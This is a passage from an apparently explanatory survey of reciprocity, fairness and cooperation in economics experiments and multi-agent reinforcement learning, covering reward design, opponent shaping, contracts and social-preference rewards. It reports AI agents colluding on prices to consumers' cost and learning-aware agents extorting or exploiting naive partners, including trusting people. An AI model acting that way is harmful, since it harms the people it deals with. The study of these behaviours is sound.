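Intention strongly affected how people responded to harm. Its effect on their response to help was smaller and not statistically significant, though the study had few participants. Offerman also asked responders how they felt. Deliberate harm made them much angrier than accidental harm, but deliberate and accidental help pleased them about equally. Gary Charness found a similar asymmetry in experiments where "workers" chose how hard to work after learning their wage. They worked less for a low wage if the employer had set it than if a random device had, but the source of a high wage made little difference.

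Field experiments support this. Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe hired people for a job at a projected €15 an hour. Compared with workers whose pay stayed the same, those who then learned that they would get €10 produced 21% less, and those who got €20 produced about the same amount. In another of their experiments, a surprise bonus of €7 raised output by only about 5%, but a gift-wrapped thermos flask worth €7 raised it by about 25%. The flask was more clearly a deliberate kindness than the cash was.

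Fehr and Charness suggest several reasons why gratitude is harder to produce than resentment. People may feel losses more keenly than gains. They may also take a certain amount of kindness for granted and notice only its absence. Most experimenters never asked participants what they considered kind, so some may have failed to find gratitude because nobody felt kindly treated.

People probably care less about intentions than about inequality overall. Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest estimated both motives in a representative sample of the Dutch population and found that inequity aversion was stronger. Anthropologists have found that people in many non-Western societies give less weight than Westerners to whether someone did harm on purpose. A machine trained to imitate the Western participants in these studies might retaliate more dependably than it returned favours, which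 most designers would not want.

### Paying to punish

The standard test of costly punishment is the public goods game, a social dilemma for a group. In the version Gintis's chapter describes, each of ten players gets $1 a round and can keep it or put it in a common fund. Every dollar in the fund pays 50 cents to each of the ten. If everyone contributes for ten rounds, each player ends up with $50. A lone free-rider gets $55 while the others get $45. If nobody contributes, each player gets $10. In experiments, people typically contribute about half their money at first, but contributions fall towards zero as the game continues.

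Contributions may decline because players learn that they earn more by free-riding. But when James Andreoni restarted the game with the same people in new groups, contributions returned to their original level. He suggested that cooperators had been punishing free-riders in the only way they could, by not contributing. Withholding contributions also hurts the other cooperators.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce a particular person's earnings. They also reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher could not benefit from any improvement in the punished player's behaviour. A selfish player would never punish under these conditions. Many players punished free-riders anyway, and contributions rose substantially and stayed up. People will also pay to punish on behalf of others. In a 2004 experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, 46% of onlookers paid to punish a player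 who had defected on a cooperator.

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, participants spent a good deal on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This is called antisocial punishment, and where it was common, the chance to punish did little to increase cooperation. Some of it may have been revenge by free-riders for punishment they had received earlier. Rabin's formula would treat that revenge as ordinary reciprocity, because it considers only whether a player thinks others have been unkind to her and has no term for whether she deserved it.

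Critics also doubt that people punish like this outside the laboratory. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that there was little field evidence of individuals accepting a real loss to punish strangers. Defenders replied that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so punishment should be hard to observe. Critics objected that the theory would then count as supported whether or not people observed punishment.

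### Writing reciprocity down

Suppose a designer wants a machine to reject an 8/2 offer when the proposer could have split the money equally, but accept it when he had no choice. Her simplest option is a reward that depends only on the final payoffs. In both situations, accepting gives the machine 2 and the proposer 8, and rejecting gives them both nothing. Each action therefore earns the same reward in both situations, so the machine will make the same choice in both.

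She can solve this by making the reward depend on the options the proposer had. The table uses the reciprocity formula with *λ* = 0.5. The machine could leave the proposer with 0 or 8 points, so its own kindness is measured from the midpoint, 4.

| Proposer's options | Reward for accepting 8/2 | Reward for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 8/2 or 5/5 | −1 | 3 |
| 8/2 only | 2 | 0 |

The machine needs to observe the proposer's options, but the method otherwise stays the same. This kind of redescription also made sense of Sen's polite guest. Hodgson's worry that redescription can accommodate anything matters less to a designer, because she is choosing an objective, not testing a theory. She still has to decide which features of the situation ought to count.

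Beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose A moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates, and B has a weight of 0.5. If B believes A expected it to defect whatever happened, A's cooperation looks very generous, because A expected to give B 5 points instead of 1. B then does better to cooperate (4.5 against 3.5). If B believes A expected it to copy A's move, A expected to give B only 3 points instead of 1, and B does better to defect (4.25 against 3.75). B's best reply therefore depends on what it believes A expected, even though the moves, options and points are the same in both cases.

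So B wants to cooperate only if A didn't expect it to. Their beliefs and behaviour are consistent only if B answers cooperation with cooperation two times in three and A expects this. If a designer trained B on this utility, the reward for a given move would change during training. As B learned to cooperate, A would come to expect it, and defecting would start to bring B a higher reward.

Rabin argued that no payoffs attached to actions alone could reproduce his model. His example is a couple who want to go out together, though the man prefers the opera and the woman prefers boxing. If each expects the other to go to the boxing, he strictly prefers to join her. But if he thinks she is going to the boxing while expecting him to be at the opera, he concludes that she is giving up an evening together to spite him, and with small enough stakes he strictly prefers to stay at the opera. Her action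 is the same in both cases, so a table of payoffs for the four combinations of actions can't represent both preferences.

Games of this kind are called psychological games. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) extends a program for checking the behaviour of multi-agent systems so that it can find the equilibria of such games. Everyone's beliefs are correct in equilibrium, so the method replaces each belief with the probability of the action it is about. In one example, an author's proposal goes at random to one of two reviewers, one of whom always rejects. The other gets 1 if she rejects, and 6 times the chance of success she thinks the author expects if she accepts. If the author expects her to accept with probability *p*, his overall chance is *p*/2, so accepting is worth 3*p* to her. There are three equilibria, in which she never accepts, accepts a third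 of the time, or always accepts. A designer can use the program to list these equilibria, but not to predict which one a pair of learning agents would reach.

### What no Markov reward can express

A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues found five conditions necessary for such a reward, and reciprocity can violate the last, which allows an earlier step to affect a later preference only by scaling it by a discount factor. Suppose an agent cooperates in one history and defects in another. A reciprocator prefers to cooperate if both histories start with a kind act by its partner, but prefers to defect if both start with an unkind one. A discount factor can weaken or remove a preference, but can't reverse it.

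The designer could get around this by including a record of the partner's earlier behaviour in what the agent observes at each step, or by letting the reward depend on the whole history. In the second case the first four conditions are enough, because she can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But keeping track of histories takes memory. A prisoner's dilemma repeated ten times has 4¹⁰ possible histories, more than a million, and an agent that treats each as a separate case will learn very slowly.

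In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which behaviour she wants and has to communicate it to a learner, Bob, through rewards. Her goal might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. The paper proves that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express. In one example, Bob moves around a grid and Alice wants him always to go in the same direction, but doesn't mind which. If Bob's state is only his position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

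The same problem arises with equal treatment. Suppose a machine deals equally often with two partners, X and Y, and its designer will accept either cooperation or defection as long as it treats them alike. Let *x* be the extra reward for cooperating with X instead of defecting, and *y* the same for Y. Defecting on both must earn more than cooperating with only one, so *x* and *y* must both be negative. But cooperating with both must also earn more than cooperating with only one, so *x* and *y* must both be positive. No reward that depends only on the current encounter can meet both requirements, so the designer would have to include in the state how the machine has been treating the other partner.

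Abel and colleagues found these failures in nearly every setting they tried. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and some of the sets were impossible to express with a reward function. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function if one exists and reports if none does, though it requires a complete description of the environment. Finally, they proved that a task may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both, so a designer who isn't sure where her machine will operate may not be able to find one that is right everywhere.

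A reward function can easily express some kinds of reciprocity. A designer who knows exactly which moves she wants can reward each of them, as with the player who cooperated only in rounds 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the state includes the partner's last move, she can reward the agent for copying it. But she then has to know the right action in every state, and reinforcement learning is appealing partly because the designer doesn't need to know that. For more general preferences, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that adding up rewards is sufficient only under an extra condition, and that otherwise the agent also needs a signal that multiplies later rewards.

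*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three classes of task: those with several objectives, those in which the designer cares about risk, and modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does. Judging a proposer by the offers he could have made is modal. The designer in the 8/2 example could handle it only because she could list his options in advance. In a more open setting, such as a negotiation between two companies, the machine would have to work out for itself what the other side could have offered.

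### Rewarding an agent for matching its partner

One early workaround avoids beliefs about beliefs. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agents together. "Innovators" were trained to maximize only their own reward. "Imitators" also received a penalty equal to the square of the difference between their own recent "niceness" and the innovator's, which encouraged them to be as nice as the innovator.

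In a simplified version for our game, cooperating has a niceness of 1 and defecting 0. The imitator moves second and loses *c* if its niceness differs from its partner's. If its partner cooperates, the imitator gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *c* by defecting, so it cooperates if *c* is more than 2. If its partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and −*c* by cooperating, so it defects. The reward depends on what the partner did, but not on what anyone expected.

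In richer environments, someone has to define niceness. The researchers tried writing a measure by hand for each game, such as how much waste an agent had cleared from a shared river. They also tried training a neural network to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward, compared with what the innovator usually did in that situation. In a two-player game called Coins, an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The network learned to score taking the other player's coins at about −0.35 and harmless actions near zero.

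By this measure, as in Rabin's model, an agent gets no credit for kindness it was forced to show, because it did what it always does in that situation. But the measure can't distinguish an agent that has no choice from one that always makes the same choice. If an innovator stole every coin it could, the network would learn to expect theft and give it a score of zero. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the innovators' behaviour varied enough for the network to learn from. This reward also changes as the agents' policies change.

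With either measure, imitators made selfish innovators more cooperative. In Coins, pairs with an imitator earned more in total than selfish pairs. In Cleanup, where five players need a clean river for apples to grow, the innovator periodically went to clear waste and the imitators followed. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players pick too many, selfish groups exhausted the supply early, while groups with imitators made it last longer. Only copying the innovator's typical actions did not help. An imitator has to respond within the same game for the innovator to learn that its own behaviour has consequences.

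The method requires the imitator and the innovator to have the same actions and payoffs, because the network scores the imitator's conduct using what it learned from the innovator's. This rules out pairs such as a buyer and a seller. In Coins, the imitators did worse than an earlier method that learned separate policies for cooperating and defecting and switched between them. Eccles and colleagues think that switching gave a sharper response, which was easier for a partner to learn from.

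They also took an innovator that had learned to clean the river alongside four imitators, placed several copies of it together, and continued training. The copies soon stopped cleaning, and the group's reward collapsed. The innovator's objective had always been selfish, and it had cooperated only because cooperating alongside the imitators increased its own reward.

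## Cooperation without caring about others

A selfish objective like the innovator's appeals to a designer because an agent's own points are easy to write down as a reward, and because she doesn't have to decide how much the agent should care about others or what counts as kindness. She can instead arrange things so that cooperating earns the agent more points, or change how the agent chooses.

### Repeated play

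The threat to defect forever after any defection can keep two selfish players cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma if their discount factor *γ* is at least 0.5. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *γ*) to each of them, while a player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The two are equal when *γ* is 0.5. We can also read *γ* as the chance of another round, so the threat still works, just barely, if the players toss a coin after every round to decide whether to go on. If they know which round is the last, however, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

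Sustaining cooperation requires more patience when the threatened punishment is milder. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A player facing it could defect every other round and alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, which beats steady cooperation if *γ* is below 2/3.

But threats can sustain almost any outcome. In our game, the folk theorem implies that if the players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets more than 1, the amount it can guarantee itself by defecting. For example, B might always cooperate while A defects every second round, with both defecting forever if either departs from this plan. A averages 4 points and B averages 1.5. With *γ* = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because B would get less by refusing. Both players defecting forever is also an equilibrium.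 *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) notes that equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, so it isn't enough for learning agents to reach one.

The players may also cooperate in ways that harm others. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence that sellers' algorithms cooperated in this way at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, and that drivers paid more as a result.

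### Learning about a partner who is learning

Selfish agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning rarely find the cooperative equilibria. Each treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. At first the partner cooperates more or less at random, whatever the agent does, so defecting earns more in every round and both agents learn to defect.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) changed the learning rule but kept the reward selfish. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its policy to do better against its partner's current policy, while a learner using their method, LOLA, adjusts to the policy its partner will have after its next learning step. The LOLA learner can influence that step. A partner maximizing its own reward will learn to cooperate with an agent that reciprocates, so the LOLA learner earns more by learning to reciprocate.

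In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 a round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. The table shows what a player got in a further experiment, depending on its own rule and its partner's.

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
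|---|---|---|
| **Player is naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Player uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A selfish player therefore does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses.

The original method worked best when each learner could see its partner's parameters. In Coin Game, LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with this access, but only about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves. Each learner also assumes that its partner is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *LOQA* (2024) lists attempts to fix such problems, including one method that removes this inconsistency. Another method, from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), blends LOLA with a more cautious rule, because LOLA learners can fail by acting as if their partners will comply. The results also depend on how large a learning step each learner expects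 its partner to take. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two LOLA learners almost always reached mutual cooperation when each assumed that the other's steps were about three times their true size. When they assumed much smaller steps, they behaved like naive learners and defected.

Meulemans and colleagues use extortion to explain this route to cooperation. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated dilemma can make cooperation its partner's best option and still keep most of the gains. In our game, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, 7/26 after it exploits its partner, and never after mutual defection. A partner who always cooperates averages 1.9 points a round while the extortioner averages 3.7, but no other strategy would earn the partner more.

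Learning-aware agents, which take their partners' learning into account, discovered extortion when they trained with naive learners. When two extortioners then trained together, each pressured the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating. Cooperation required training with both kinds of partner. In groups of only learning-aware agents, no agent could observe how a naive partner responded, and all of them defected.

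In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got the same effect without a special learning rule. Their agents were sequence models, which predict and act from the whole history of a game. They played half their games with each other and half with simple strategies drawn at random. They had to work out which partner they had from its moves and adapt within the game, which made them open to extortion, and they learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only with each other learned to defect, as did agents that knew from the start whom they were facing.

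LOLA requires too much computation for large language models, because the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapts a successor that requires less, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would have expected. The method adds a term to the usual update: the partner's advantage multiplied by the agent's own recent advantages. Training therefore strengthens actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly. The term looks a lot like Rabin's product of two kindnesses, though its inventors derived it from the agent's own reward.

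Models averaged 2.96 points a round in the repeated dilemma with the extra term and 1.0 without it. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. Training also requires the partner's advantage values, which a rival company might not share, although the finished model doesn't need them.

Selfish agents of this kind have little reason not to exploit a partner who can't resist. In a game about dividing items, Piche and colleagues' models earned 134 points against unconditional cooperators, who earned 103. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models that steered naive partners into an exploitable position in the standard dilemma. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce a learning rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs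 and the moves in each game. Two agents using the rule cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, but against a naive learner, the agent ended up cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. A person who adapts trustingly to such an agent could be exploited in the same way.

### Contracts and readable programs

Threats are unnecessary if the players can bind themselves in advance. Suppose both sign a contract under which a player who defects gives the other 2.5 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

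| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any fine above 2 would have the same effect. Selfish players would sign, because they get 3 points each with the contract and 1 without it.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, generalised this idea to games with many steps. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts. They proved that if the proposer has a rich enough choice of contracts and everyone can see the state of the game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total. (Subgame-perfect equilibria rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out.)

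However, the proposer can keep the whole gain. In our game, it could charge the other player 2 points for signing. The proposer would then have 5 points and the other player 1, no more than that player would have had without a contract. Limiting the transfers would make the outcome fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem either, because the equilibria may no longer maximise the total.

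The researchers also trained agents in groups of two, four and eight. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total at every group size, unlike agents that trained separately without contracts or could only give each other gifts. In Cleanup, one agent could pay others for each piece of waste they removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points for each moment of delay, while cars lost 1. The ambulance could pay the cars to let it through, so it would not have needed repeated threats or appeals to mutual benefit.

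Ordinary training with contracts worked poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, because the proposer had to judge contracts before the agents had learned how to respond to them. Training worked better when the agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned which to propose and accept.

These agents could not break a contract, because the program changed their rewards automatically. Gintis criticizes economists for assuming that enforcement is free, and his criticism applies here too. Someone also has to define defection and detect it, which is easy when an agent chooses between two buttons but hard when it has promised to negotiate in good faith.

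Players can also commit themselves by acting through computer programs whose code others can read. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz imagined a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. If both submit the same program, one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they get 3 points each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1 point. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium. It makes mutual cooperation possible even though the game is played only once and neither player cares about the other.

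*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the arrangement is fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the programs are no longer identical and both defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the endless regress that seems to arise when each tries to prove what the other will do. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

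*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two copies of FairBot cooperate. If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true. FairBot's proof system can prove this conditional from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, and both copies cooperate. If the other program is going to defect, FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

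Mutual defection is still an equilibrium among programs that can read each other's code, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows, though it is no longer the only one. The larger practical obstacle is that most of today's agents are neural networks, and developers can't prove much about how these agents will behave. Hadfield and Koh mention work on agents that rely on predictions of each other's behaviour, which may be more realistic than relying on proof.

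### What if everyone did this?

Both contracts and threats work by making defection expensive. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013 that an agent might cooperate without any such penalty if it asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They called this agent *Homo moralis*, and derived its preferences from a model of which ones evolution would favour. Its utility has a weight *κ* (kappa) between 0 and 1:

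*U* = (1 − *κ*) × own points + *κ* × own points if everyone did the same

At *κ* = 0 the agent is the selfish Homo economicus. At *κ* = 1 the agent ignores what others do and picks the action it would like everyone to take. Alger and Weibull associate this choice with Immanuel Kant's test for moral rules.

In our prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to Homo moralis and mutual defection is worth 1, since everyone is already doing the same. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3*κ*, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ* = 5 − 4*κ*. The agent therefore cooperates with defectors once *κ* reaches 1/3 and with cooperators once it reaches 1/2. From 1/2 upwards, cooperating is dominant. (This assumes that the agent settles on a single move. If it can also randomise, it needs a *κ* of 2/3 to cooperate for certain, because a world in which everyone cooperates half the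 time isn't so bad.)

The formula does not include the other player's points, and the agent's behaviour can differ sharply from an altruist's. Suppose two programs must choose a file format. They get 2 points each if both use the new one, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. An altruist who knows that its partner will use the old format will use it too, since that is better for both. Homo moralis with a *κ* above 1/2 will still use the new format, and both will get nothing.

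The economist John Roemer models cooperation by keeping people's ordinary preferences but changing how they choose. A standard player asks whether it would gain by changing its own action while everyone else's stays the same. Roemer's Kantian optimiser asks whether it would gain if everyone changed their action in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, it compares the 3 points it gets if everyone cooperates with the 1 point it gets if everyone defects, so it cooperates.

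Roemer's approach also works when people do different amounts of something. Suppose two fishers share a lake, and each catches 12 fish an hour minus one for every hour in their combined fishing time. If each fishes for 3 hours, each catches 18. One of them could catch 20.25 by fishing for an extra hour and a half while the other stays at 3 hours, but if both keep adjusting to each other they will end up fishing 4 hours each and catching only 16. A Kantian optimiser at 3 hours instead considers whether it would like both of them to fish, say, 10% longer, and it would not, because both would catch less. The same is true if one fishes for 4 hours and the other for 2, so the method stops them from overfishing but doesn't ensure that they share the lake equally.

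In team reasoning, developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others, each player asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does its own part. This again leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but players can have different parts. If a lone defector got 7 points instead of 5, the team's total would be highest when one player cooperated and the other defected, and they would need a way to decide who does which. In Sugden's version, a player should do its part only if it has reason to expect the others to do theirs, so it would not stick to the new file format with a partner who was sure to use the old one.

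A selfish agent might also cooperate because its own choice is evidence of what its partner will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent can notice that a partner built like itself tends to act as it does. If it faces an exact copy, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. To cooperate in our game, it would need to be at least 5/7 (about 71%) sure that its partner will make the same choice.

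In evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theorists object that when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, its choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything, and defecting brings more points whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarities between agents are part of the world, and that an accurate predictor should not ignore them.

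### Preferences or reasoning

Theorists disagree about where to put cooperation in their models. Alger and Weibull put it in the preferences, so their agents still choose best replies, and economists can use the usual methods to find equilibria and can estimate *κ* from what people do. Roemer thinks people can more easily learn that cooperating serves their own interests than come to care about others, so he sees no need for unusual preferences. Critics can answer that a fisher who gives up 20.25 fish for 18 evidently wants something besides fish. We can describe the fisher's motive, like that of Sen's promise-keeper, as either a preference or a rule that overrides preferences.

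An agent's choices in a single game may not show whether it is selfish, because the Homo moralis formula also describes a selfish agent who thinks there is a probability *κ* that its partner will copy it, and that otherwise the partner will do whatever the agent already expected. But if both agents learn that the partner is an unrelated program that always cooperates, the selfish agent will defect, while Homo moralis with a *κ* above 1/2 will still cooperate.

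A new rule of choice can also be a hidden form of concern for others. Mossakowski and Grass propose that people and advanced AI systems should look for Berge equilibria, in which each player does what is best for the others. Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. But an agent that follows this rule is hard to distinguish from one that wants its partner to get points.

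The choice among these agents determines what a designer has to specify. If she builds Homo moralis, she can use ordinary reinforcement learning, but she has to choose *κ* and work out what would happen if everyone acted alike. She also has to decide what counts as acting alike when, for example, one agent is buying and the other is selling. If she builds a Kantian optimiser, she can still use the agent's own points as the reward, but ordinary training won't produce one, because it rewards an agent for exploiting cooperators. She could instead train several copies with a single shared policy, so that any change to one changes them all. Team reasoning requires a goal for the team, which brings back the question of how to weigh its members' payoffs. An evidential agent needs good judgement about which partners resemble it.

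In practice, a training method can blur these distinctions. In the first stage of training, Lee and colleagues gave 40% of the weight to games between two copies of the rule, crediting each copy with the pair's average payoff, and the rest to games with other kinds of partner. In a symmetric game, this amounts to scoring the rule partly by how well it would do if everyone used it. The training objective therefore resembles that of Homo moralis with a *κ* of 0.4, although they describe the aim as maximising the agent's own return.

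With Kantian optimisation, the designer must also decide who counts as "everyone". Two pricing algorithms would raise their prices if each chose the price that would earn sellers the most if all of them charged it. They might not do so if the calculation also included what customers would have to pay.

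## Learning agents trained with social rewards

The formulas for altruism and inequity aversion rank outcomes for an agent that already knows what each move leads to. Without a payoff table, an agent also has to learn what cooperating involves and which of its actions eventually help or harm others. In the past decade, researchers have added these formulas to the rewards of reinforcement learners in small video games to test whether the formulas still produce cooperation.

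### Three test games

Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas. The games last many steps, and cooperating requires a whole policy rather than a single move. Eccles and colleagues tested their imitators in two such games, Cleanup and Harvest.

In Cleanup, agents get 1 point for each apple they eat in an orchard, but the apples stop growing when a nearby river gets too dirty. An agent earns nothing for cleaning the river and has to leave the orchard to do it. The river starts out so dirty that no apples grow until an agent cleans it.

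In Harvest, apples grow without any work, but an apple grows back only if others remain nearby, so a completely empty patch never recovers. In a 2018 version, an apple has a 5% chance of regrowing in an empty spot at each step if at least three apples remain within two squares, and a 0.5% chance if only one does. Regrowth takes 20 steps on average in a full patch and 200 in a nearly empty one. In both games, agents can also fire a beam, which makes them lose 1 point and any agent they hit lose 50.

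Escape Room is simpler. At each step, every agent goes to a lever, goes to a door or stays where it is. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If enough agents pull it at once, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10 points. With five agents, three of whom must pull, the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

Agents rewarded only for their own success do badly in all three. In Escape Room, pulling the lever only lowers the puller's reward, so selfish agents learn not to pull it. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans benefits only later and in a different place, and it has to share the apples with the agents that stayed in the orchard. In Harvest, an agent that spares the last apple in a patch may lose it to the next agent that comes along.

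### Prosocial agents in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, began with an easier problem, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two players can hunt a stag together for 2 points each, or forage for a safe 1 point. If a player who hunts alone loses 2 points, a selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. Learners that start out doubtful therefore forage, see each other foraging, and become more doubtful.

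The researchers made agents altruistic, using a version of the earlier formula in which the two weights add up to 1:

*U* = (1 − *s*) × own points + *s* × partner's points

With *s* = 0.5, the agent also counts the injury its partner would suffer by hunting alone, and it should hunt once it is 37.5% sure that its partner will too. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising *s* for either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations of this simple game, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. So a designer who cares only about her own agent's points might still want that agent to care about its partner.

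The effect was weaker in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one in the middle interacting with each of the others, making the middle agent prosocial often led the whole group to hunt. When every agent interacted with every other, making one prosocial had little influence. In another game, each player's payoff depended on the lowest effort anyone made, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. The researchers also warned that in a true social dilemma, unlike a stag hunt, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

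### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took on Cleanup and Harvest, using Fehr and Schmidt's formula as the reward. They first had to decide when one agent counts as being ahead of another. Agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mostly measure who had just found an apple. The researchers instead gave each agent a running total that fades:

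*e* = *f* × previous *e* + latest reward

*U* = latest reward − *α* × average shortfall − *β* × average lead

An agent's shortfall relative to another agent is the amount by which its *e* is below the other's, and its lead is the amount by which its *e* is above. If *f* = 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it, 0.9 a step later, and so on.

The strongest results came with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. These values aren't comparable to the averages of 0.533 and 0.326 from experiments on people, because these agents are penalized again at every step for as long as a gap lasts. With *f* = 0.9, the penalties for a lead of one apple add up to 10*β*.

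The two penalties, which the researchers describe as simple models of envy (*α*) and guilt (*β*), worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to have two members clean regularly and ate many more apples, while envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the orchard. It fined agents that ate too much, and they learned to leave more apples, though the fines destroyed much of the group's gains.

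Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. In Harvest it has to refrain from eating, and whether it is ahead depends on the changing layout of the apples, so guilt is a poor guide. A fine, however, comes just when an agent overeats.

Delaying the penalties eliminated the benefits. The social terms therefore seem to help partly by turning a distant consequence into an immediate one, which is much easier to learn from. Guilt also had to be common in the group, since selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

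### Mixed populations

Most early experiments gave every agent in a group the same preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied them. They described how rewards are divided by an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent had a target angle and this reward:

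*U* = own reward − *w* × |target angle − actual angle|

They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing a new group of five for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the results for four kinds of population. Equality is 1 if all agents get the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Targets | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
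|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic populations produced a lot and divided it very unequally. If every agent wants the rewards to go to others, they can't all succeed, because some of them have to eat the apples. A few agents specialised in eating while the rest worked for them.

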